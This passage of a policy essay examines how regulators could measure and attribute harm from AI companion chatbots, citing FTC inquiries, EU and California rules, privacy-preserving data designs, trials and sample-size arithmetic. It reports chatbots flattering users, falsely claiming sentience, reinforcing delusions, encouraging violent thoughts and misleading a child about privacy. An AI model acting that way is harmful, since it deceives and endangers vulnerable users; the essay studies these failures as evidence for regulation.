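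The answers to that last request depend on how hard each company has looked for harm. A company that searches its logs every day will have a long list, while one that has never searched may have nothing to send. The FTC also didn't ask for hospital or death records. It should therefore get good denominators for calculating harm rates, but the numerators may reflect how hard each company searched as much as how much harm occurred.

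Hughes (2025) reported in *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* that companies began to respond in November 2025. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) in June that such studies usually take about five years, but that he expected to release this one "sometime next year". The FTC had chosen few companies because Ferguson did not want the industry to have changed by the time the report was published. He hoped the report would help legislators who were relying mainly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents.

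A report in 2027 would be quick by the FTC's standards, but it would be a one-time measurement, whereas SEBI has repeated its count several times. The FTC has also promised to publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Readers may therefore learn how heavily teenagers use companion chatbots in general without learning which chatbot has the most heavy users. The FTC would know, but it would be hard to hold a company to a public threshold if the company's own figure were secret.

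CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and declined to say more about the investigation.

An investigator may need only one well-documented incident to show that a company broke the law, so they have little reason to request records of the millions of unharmed users, which a harm study also needs. The subpoenas could still help indirectly, because FTC settlements often require a company to file compliance reports for years. A successful case might eventually give the agency something like SEBI's regular supply of data.

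### Access for researchers in Europe

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets both regulators and outside researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The European Commission and national regulators can demand data to check that these companies are obeying the DSA. Researchers can apply to a national regulator, and if it approves them, the company must give them data for studying "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

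Companies do not choose the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that it does not have the data, or that handing it over would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that it is the first generative AI service in this tier, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Article 40 has therefore produced no ChatGPT data so far. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

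The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users. But the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). If the duties cover only search, OpenAI could refuse to let researchers study conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search, such as one where it answers a boy who says he wants to die. Article 40 would then be of little use for studying harm.

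Most companion apps are likely to be entirely exempt, because the threshold is based on how many users a service has, not how many it harms. An app with two million European users would be well below it, even if all of them were lonely teenagers.

### Referrals in California

Shortly before California's governor signed SB 243, DLA Piper (2025) described it as the first state law to require specific safety protocols for AI companions. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include personal information, and the office will publish the data.

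A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have referred 50,000 people once or 5,000 people ten times each. A company that improves its detector will report more referrals even if its users are no worse off, so a trigger based on this figure would punish companies for sending people to get help. California could easily fix part of the problem by also requiring companies to report how many users they have and how many different people they referred.

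### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report individual serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. Article 72 requires them to keep monitoring their systems after release, which is how they might learn of such incidents.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not companionship, so most companion chatbots would fall outside both articles. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which might cover a death linked to ChatGPT. Under either duty, the company must first learn that someone was hurt and then suspect that its product was involved. This is hard to do from usage data alone, because someone who stops using a chatbot because they are in hospital looks much like someone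 who lost interest in it.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined whether duties like these leave any trace when an AI system fails. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that seemed irrelevant. They then ran automated keyword searches for signs that companies had met the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) and a voluntary American framework.

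The GDPR applied to 219 of the 480 incidents (46%), but for 92% of those, the public record had too little information to show whether anyone had complied. The researchers found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act in 77.1% of all the incidents. They also found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they judged Article 73 of the Act applicable.

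These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law. A company may have filed a report that no journalist mentioned, and many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The 77.1% also appears to cover all 480 incidents, although Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance, but they sometimes use "non-compliance" for both.

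Companies caught only 24 of the incidents through internal monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought the other 456 to light. Of the 24, 87.5% at least partly met the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 is a small sample and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the searches counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring, so an incident that a company caught itself was already more likely to meet the requirement.

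The 456 is probably inflated too, because a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault rarely appears in the database. Still, a regulator would be unwise to rely on companies to report harm they may never hear about. As with Yellow Cards, the regulator would also need usage figures from another source to calculate a rate.

### Getting answers without collecting secrets

Chatbot records can contain more sensitive information than brokerage records. A chatbot's records may show that a 15-year-old has stopped eating, is in love with a friend and has told nobody, whereas a broker's records show losses such as 40,000 rupees on index options. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, so companies hold a great deal of health information about minors. Users may also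 expect more privacy than they have. Brinsa describes a Character.AI chatbot that assured a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that nobody could see them.

A regulator that collected millions of these conversations would create a new target for hackers. Records can also be legally transferred to new owners, as Character.AI's bankruptcy sale shows. And teenagers who learned that the government was reading their chats might stop confiding in anyone.

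To protect users' privacy, the FTC asked companies for complaints with identifying details removed, excluded anything that communications privacy law forbids them to disclose, and told them to call its lawyers before sending sensitive health information. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. A chat that mentions a school, a brother's illness and last Saturday's football injury could still identify its author to people in the same town.

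A regulator can avoid much of the danger by leaving the chats with the company and sending it questions. It might ask how many users aged 18 to 24 received unprompted messages in March, and how many of those users mentioned self-harm within a day of receiving one. The company would run the query and return two totals.

Totals can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose 41 users in a small town mentioned self-harm, and the total falls to 40 when the query excludes people born on a certain date. Anyone who sees both totals and knows a user in the town with that birth date learns that this user may have mentioned self-harm. The company can refuse queries about small groups or add a small random number to every total. An error of five hardly matters when comparing 1,000 cases with 800, but it would make a comparison of six with four useless.

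The regulator would also have to trust the company to run the query properly. The regulator could check by setting up a few hundred test accounts, holding known conversations on them and seeing whether the company's totals include those conversations.

The company's own totals can't answer some questions. To learn how many suicidal users a company's detector misses, researchers have to look at conversations the detector did not flag. They could do this in a secure research room, a closed computer system that prevents them from copying anything and where staff check every table before it leaves. National statistics offices already give researchers access to tax and health records this way. A secure room makes leaks much less likely, but a stranger still reads the conversations, and some users would object to that more than to a company's computer counting them.

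Chats alone do not show which users later went to hospital. Finding out requires linking chatbot accounts to health records, and the most respectful way to do that is to ask users for permission. For those who agreed, the company and the health service would each send the user's identity, without any chats or diagnoses, to a trusted third party, which would replace each name with a code. Researchers would then receive the hours of use and the hospital dates under the same code, without learning who anyone was.

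Asking users for permission to link their data can distort the result if people who are harmed are less likely to agree. In the invented trial of unprompted messages, hospitals treated 0.5% of the users who got the messages and 0.4% of those who didn't. Suppose 10% of people who stay well would agree to the link, but only 5% of those who end up in hospital. The study would measure rates of about 0.25% and 0.20%, and the excess would fall from 100 extra cases per 100,000 users to 50. With 200,000 volunteers in each group, the lower end of the range would be about 21 extra cases per 100,000. The invented rule would then require the company to issue a warning, although under the true figures it would have to switch the messages off by default.

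Consent is hardest to get for minors. If a parent has to sign, the study loses teenagers who hide their chats from their parents, some of whom may be in the most danger. Lawmakers could let researchers link AI usage data to medical records without individual consent, as Denmark does for much research on its health registers. This would make the count of harms more accurate, but it would include people who never agreed to take part. That seems easier to justify for a study that needs only the dates of hospital visits than for one in which researchers read the chats.

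### Who should run the study

Companies are in some ways best placed to study their own chatbots, though they also have the most to lose if a study finds harm. They understand their logs, can start right away, and can switch a feature off for a random half of their users, which no outsider can do without their help.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots. Companies closely guard their data, so governments and outside researchers have to gather their own, slowly and often indirectly. The report recommends that legislators require transparency, citing social media, where voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a lack of public data delayed intervention.

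Companies may also know more than they publish. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner, was concerned by reports that companies offering companion chatbots "might have been warned by their own employees" that they were doing too little to protect young users (The Washington Times, 2025). If such warnings exist, an outsider could not find them in a company's published figures.

A company can mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose it tests twenty features that make no difference to users' well-being, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one test shows a benefit is

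1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a company runs twenty tests and publishes only the one that shows a benefit, readers will think it has found a feature that helps people. OpenAI's published estimates of distress may be sound, but OpenAI chose what to measure and what to release.

The FTC's order deals with selective release quite well. It required companies to hand over all research, from any period, on a possible link between their chatbots and a negative impact. This included A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product. For each study, the FTC asked for the dates, the number and ages of participants, and the findings. But if companies expect such orders, they have a reason to avoid studying harm. A regulator would therefore have to require particular studies as well as collect existing ones.

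Independent researchers can misread a company's logs, and they usually work more slowly. If they depend on the company's goodwill for access, they may also hesitate to embarrass it. Article 40 reduces this dependence by letting a regulator approve the researchers.

A sensible compromise would be to split the work between the company and an independent team. The company would assign the feature at random and supply usage records. The independent team would publish its plan in advance, as researchers do for drug trials, then obtain the hospital data and calculate the result. The company could check the analysis for mistakes but not stop its publication.

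### The smallest useful dataset

A harm study would not need everything the FTC asked for. For hospital treatment after self-harm, the following would probably be enough:

| What the study needs for each person | SEBI's equivalent | Who holds it for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A code that works across companies and hospitals | Permanent Account Number | Nobody yet |
| Age group and region | Age, city and state | The company, though users may lie about their age |
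| Dates and minutes of use | Number of trades and turnover | The company |
| Product version and active features on each date | Type of contract traded | The company |
| Dates of hospital treatment for self-harm, or of death | Profit or loss after costs | Hospitals and death registries |
| Any such treatment in the year before the study | Results from earlier years | Hospitals |

Researchers would need the same information about similar people who did not have the feature. In the invented trial, that makes 400,000 rows, and 1,800 of them would include a hospital visit during the year.

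The FTC's order covers some of this, but only as totals for each age group. Totals would not reveal whether most of the people who went to hospital were using a chatbot for five hours a night. The code is also important when people use several chatbots, because without it a teenager who uses both ChatGPT and Character.AI would count as two users, and neither company could tell that the other was involved.

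The table contains no conversations, and researchers don't need them to find out whether unprompted messages increase the number of people hospitalized. They would need conversations to learn why the messages did harm, and a few thousand from adult volunteers might be enough to start with. Even without conversations, the dataset would be sensitive because it would record who had hurt themselves and how they used a companion chatbot, so it should probably stay in a secure research room.

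The main obstacle is that no single authority can easily obtain both AI companies' data and hospital records. The FTC can order OpenAI to provide data but has no regular supply of hospital records, while a health ministry with hospital records usually has no power over OpenAI. A legislature that wanted a harm study would have to give one body access to both or require the two authorities to share their data.

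## Whether the product causes the harm

Suppose a regulator obtains both sets of records and finds that people who use a companion chatbot hurt themselves nearly three times as often as people who don't. The chatbot may be dangerous, but lonely or depressed people also have more reason than others to use one, and they were already more likely to hurt themselves. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, mostly because they were ill when they arrived.

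SEBI, India's securities regulator, had little trouble linking losses to index options, because every loss it counted came from trading them. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a user becoming suicidal, since that can happen for unrelated reasons.

### The share that the product adds

The regulator needs the excess incidence, and from it the share of cases that the product accounts for:

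excess incidence = I₁ − I₀

attributable share = (I₁ − I₀) / I₁

Here I₁ is the incidence among users and I₀ is the incidence the same people would have had without the product. A regulator with good records can measure I₁ but can only estimate I₀, because it can't observe the same people both with and without the product in the same year. The easiest estimate of I₀ is the rate among non-users, but it can be badly wrong.

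An invented case has 100,000 users of a chatbot and 100,000 non-users of the same age. Without the chatbot, 1% of people with a history of depression would receive hospital treatment for self-harm in a year, as would 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| People with a history of depression | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 400 + 60 = 460 | 100 + 90 = 190 |
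| Cases that hospitals record | 500 | 190 |

A regulator that compared 500 with 190 would blame the chatbot for 310 cases, or 62% of the total. The chatbot added 40 cases, or 8%, because 460 would have occurred without it. The regulator could get the right answer by comparing depressed users with depressed non-users, and other users with other non-users, if its records showed who had been depressed. Its records are unlikely to show who had just been through a breakup, so it probably couldn't adjust for that in the same way.

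The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not as the primary cause. If an episode would not have happened without both a drug and a chatbot, it counts in full towards both, so the shares of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. A regulator of chatbots therefore doesn't have to show that nothing else contributed.

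### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial accounts for both depression and breakups, because chance spreads them evenly between large groups. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to measuring I₀. The trial recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. It assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this.

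Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly.

The result is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the two weeks they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If that explains the effect, a regulator that monitored only companion apps would miss it.

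One reason to be cautious is that participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had stopped using AI for longer reported much less AI use than the others, but the ChatGPT records that about half the participants shared show no significant difference. People who misjudge their own use may also misjudge how lonely they are. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, probably including the most dependent users.

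*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports another trial, which gave people a companion instead of taking one away. Participants either chatted with a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The researchers found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, reports 183 participants, and adds that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with about 90 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, so the trial could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit.

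Some chatbots seem to help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI therapy chatbot improved significantly compared with those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and a chatbot built for treatment may have little in common with one built to keep people talking. Still, a regulator can't assume that the excess incidence is above zero.

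### Trials of one design against another

A rule aimed at a single feature needs a narrower comparison, between the chatbot with the feature and the same chatbot without it.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Voice users ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than text users and slightly less lonely, by 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 4. Discussing personal topics made people slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but less dependent than discussing anything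 they liked.

These figures adjust for how long people talked, which makes the comparison of voices hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, while people with text averaged 4.4. If a voice does harm by keeping people talking, an analysis that holds time constant will hide that harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

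Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's friendliness directly by adjusting the internal activity of an open model. The five versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and sought a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. People with the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no different from that of people with the colder versions, and any effect on their social health was too small to detect.

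The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people assigned to discuss emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group did about as well as those people and the politics group did better, so the gap may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation group.

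Kirk and colleagues report a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology, of 23. For every 23 people given a friendlier version of the AI instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. The number is the reciprocal of the excess incidence, which is about 4.3 percentage points. The statistical evidence is borderline, because they tested for a change in one direction only. It is firmer for people who had both a friendly version and emotional conversations, where the number is 11. But the "harm" is a pattern in people's ratings, and a regulator would have to decide whether wanting something more while liking it less is an injury.

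The clearest effects come from trials of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants preferred the sycophantic model, but after a single conversation, those who used it were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who used the other model.

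In another of the experiments, people who believed the advice came from an AI were swayed about as much as people who believed it came from a person, which is a further reason to doubt that reminding users they are talking to a machine protects them. A warm, human tone made no significant difference either, so a rule would have to address what the chatbot endorses rather than its tone.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer. Personal advice from a sycophantic model left them less satisfied with their real social lives and made them expect to work harder to be understood by those closest to them. Their mood was no worse than that of people given neutral or challenging advice.

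### Heavy users

The more worrying findings concern people who use chatbots a lot, and these are correlations even when they come from a trial. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, but participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which doesn't account for someone whose life got much worse in the second week. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for five hours a night.

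The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. It ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, but these users, too, had chosen how much to talk.

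In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the benefit of stopping AI use had almost no relation to how long people had been using it each day, though it was larger for those with older accounts. If heavy use makes people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The result suggests that the correlation between chatbot use and loneliness arises at least partly because lonely people use chatbots more. It doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all the participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

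*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study here, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users but reached only 439 of them again about 12 months later. In the second survey, people who were still heavily engaged with chatbots reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person accounted for most of this link. How intensively people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later; the link was indirect, through their use at the second survey. Because that survey measured chatbot use, well-being and time with others together, it can't establish which changed first. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to the chatbot.

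*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and describes a correlation between problematic use and mental health symptoms. The same correlation would be expected whether the chatbot caused the symptoms, the symptoms drove the use, or both, so more correlational studies would not settle whether chatbots cause the harm.

### When a companion disappears

A company creates a natural experiment when it changes its product on a date that users did not choose. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. These include OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a model that some users regarded as a friend, and Character.AI's decision to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. The paper compares Reddit posts before and after each change, using other Reddit communities to account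 for general trends. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression all rose immediately. Suicidal expression rose more when the change removed or severely restricted what had sustained users' relationship with the AI.

The way Do and colleagues chose the changes probably exaggerates the rise. Except when users lost their companion altogether, they included a change only if there was a documented negative reaction, which builds part of the result into the sample. Upset users are also more likely to post in the week of a change, and a post that mentions suicide doesn't show that anyone was injured.

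Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the companions had been good for people, because users might be as distressed at losing one that had made them dependent as at losing one that had helped them. Zhao and colleagues' participants became less lonely without AI, but they had volunteered, mostly used it for work and knew they would get it back. A regulator would also get a different value of I₀ from people who never had a companion than from people who had one taken away, so a harm study that justifies keeping new users off a companion does not justify cutting off existing ones. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

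*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who took up AI companions with similar people and compared how each group's posts changed over time. This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as a generally gloomy way of writing. Do and colleagues summarise a study of this design as finding more signs of distress among companion users, although those interviewed also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. The method fails if people start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse, which seems likely.

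Researchers could make better use of hospital records by studying natural experiments. For example, they could check whether self-harm fell among 17-year-olds, compared with 18-year-olds, after Character.AI shut minors out of open-ended chat. The FCA used similar reasoning when it compared payday loan applicants just above and just below lenders' cut-offs. But an effect would be hard to detect if few 17-year-olds had used the app. If 5% had used it and it had doubled their risk, the change would reduce self-harm in the whole age group by only about 5%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide.

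### Chat logs and case reports

None of these studies shows how a conversation goes wrong. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people, mostly from the users themselves or through a support group, and used an AI model to label 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a declaration of romantic interest. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

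Those are serious failures whatever caused the delusions, and a regulator could reasonably act on them as defects. But they don't establish an excess incidence of delusions. Moore and colleagues chose people who reported harm, left out logs without evidence of delusions, and had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well. If 80% of replies in ordinary conversations are also sycophantic, sycophancy alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. They also acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience "could promote or result from" excessive use.

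Doctors' case reports add a medical history. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinated voices. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever and a week of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia. The messages suggest that the chatbot probably played a part, but an infection or lack of sleep may have started the episode, with the chatbot influencing what her delusions were about. The chatbot may also have kept her awake.

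The most common harm in the Danish health records was worsening delusions, which PsyPost reports in 11 of the 38 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study does not document a direct causal link. It also quotes one of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who thinks the rise in such notes is partly due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that this kind of evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

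Tests of the models make the suggested mechanism more believable. Au Yeung and colleagues cite simulated conversations, based on cases reported in the media, in which every model tested reinforced the user's delusions to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns where one was needed.

A single case is stronger evidence of harm if the patient recovers after quitting the chatbot and relapses after using it again. But patients in hospital usually start medication and lose their phones at about the same time, so either change could explain a recovery, and a doctor could not ethically return the phone to test whether the patient relapses.

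### Why a thousand people are too few

The trials can detect small changes in loneliness because everyone has a loneliness score. Severe harm is rare, and almost all the participants will never experience it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose a chatbot doubles a harm from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 people a year. The bracket comes to about 0.0003, the squared difference is 0.00000001, and n is about 235,000. Other rates give very different answers:

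| Yearly cases per 10,000 people, without and with the product | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 235,000 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 4.3 million |
| 40 and 50 (as in the invented trial of unprompted messages) | 70,000 |
| 100 and 200 | 2,300 |

Even with 235,000 people in each group, the result would depend on about 70 cases. A year-long trial of 1,000 people, half of them exposed to the doubled risk, would have an 86% chance of containing no cases, and a four-week trial would have about a 99% chance. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no effect on emotional health is therefore not evidence against a harm this rare.

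Researchers with a thousand participants therefore have to use proxies such as loneliness or dependence. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm, and in these trials even the milder measures did not change together. Zhao and colleagues found a change in loneliness but not in general well-being, and Kirk and colleagues found stronger attachment without worse mental health. If a feature raised loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a regulator could not tell from these trials how many more people would hurt themselves.

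As the last row suggests, researchers could run a much smaller trial if they recruited people already at high risk, such as those who had recently harmed themselves. The result would apply only to people like them, but that is the group a regulator would most want to protect. However, experiments on people at such high risk are also the hardest to justify.

### Whether companies' own tests could supply the answer

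Companies that already give different users different versions of a product could run much larger trials. A trial with two groups of 235,000 would need about one in 1,700 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. It would need about one in seven of the 3.5 million daily visitors that Do and colleagues cite for Character.AI in 2024, and a small companion app would have too few users.

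OpenAI already has some of the necessary tools. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers and conversation labels to internal user identifiers and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months, without anyone reading the chats. They had no hospital records, so they could not have detected a serious injury unless the user wrote about it.

An ordinary feature test may also be too short. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth session, that lead had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. A company that tested the same feature for a week would have overestimated its lasting appeal and missed the later rise in sadness.

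Some users in the test group may never encounter the feature, and some in the other group may find the same feature in a rival's app. If only half the test group used a feature that doubled their risk, the group's rate of harm would rise from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000. The trial would then need about 785,000 people in each group, more than three times as many as if the whole test group used it.

Scale also makes consent harder. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, obtained informed consent from every participant and continuously monitored their welfare. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds for a week without asking them individually, and the published results caused an outcry. A chatbot company could expect a worse outcry if it tested whether a feature drove people to self-harm without telling them.

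The most defensible trial would remove a risk, as the invented trial did when it switched off unprompted messages for half the users. A company could also release a new feature to users in random order, so that those still waiting for it serve as a comparison group. An independent ethics board could require the company to tell users about the trial and let them opt out, keep crisis referrals on for everyone, and stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. Referrals would probably prevent some of the injuries the trial was meant to count, so it would need more people, but withholding referrals to keep the trial smaller would be indefensible.

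A trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the feature is harmful. As the evidence of harm grows, leaving the feature on for half the users becomes harder to defend, even if they already had it. Researchers could reasonably test whether a less flattering chatbot is better for adults, but they could not ethically assign 13-year-olds to sexual role-play to measure the harm. A regulator would have to decide about that feature without a trial.

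## How much proof a restriction should need

When a trial would be unethical or too slow, a regulator has to decide whether weaker evidence is enough. Financial regulators have disagreed about this. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restricted two trading products, mainly because most customers lost money on them. In 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) capped the price of payday loans after estimating the loans' effects on borrowers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required payday lenders in 2017 to check that borrowers could repay, then revoked the requirement in 2020 because it no longer thought its evidence was strong enough.

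### Losing accounts in Europe

ESMA, which works with the EU's national securities regulators, has had the power to restrict a financial product throughout the EU since January 2018. That March, it announced its first restrictions, on contracts for difference (CFDs) and binary options. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price meets a set condition and nothing if it doesn't.

ESMA relied on existing studies by national regulators. These found that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money, with average losses per investor of €1,600 to €29,000, according to ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018).

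The legal test comes from Article 40 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR). ESMA can act only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The restriction addresses a "significant investor protection concern", or a threat to financial markets or the financial system.
2. Existing EU rules do not deal with the problem.
3. National regulators have not acted, or have not done enough.

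ESMA must also check that the restriction won't do investors or markets more harm than its benefits justify. Under *Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), it decides whether a concern is significant by considering how complex the product is for its buyers, how large the issue is, how novel it is and how much leverage it offers. These factors don't include a loss rate, but a more detailed list, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Criteria and factors for the purposes of ESMA temporary product intervention powers*, adds the likelihood and scale of customers' losses. A high loss rate therefore helps ESMA's case, but no particular rate obliges it to act.

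ESMA's case on CFDs depended heavily on leverage, which lets customers take positions larger than their deposits. Some firms offered 500 to 1, so a customer who put down €1,000 could bet on €500,000 of currency, and a fall of 0.2% would wipe out the deposit. ESMA limited leverage to 30 to 1 for major currencies, where it takes a fall of 3.3% to wipe out the deposit, and to as little as 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Firms also had to start closing a customer's positions once the account fell to half the required deposit. They could no longer pursue customers for more than their accounts held or offer bonuses for trading.

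Existing rules had not solved the problem. Firms already had to give customers an appropriateness test, but could let people who failed it trade after a simple warning. Some national regulators had imposed their own limits, but many firms sold CFDs across borders.

ESMA also made each firm publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lost money over the past 12 months, and update it every quarter. The figure includes fees and losses on open positions. Customers can therefore compare firms, which SEBI's single figure for all brokers does not allow.

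ESMA (2018) banned binary options, arguing that they are essentially gambling products that nobody can sensibly use to hedge, so they have no economic benefit to set against customers' losses. It left CFDs, which people can use to hedge, on sale with limits.

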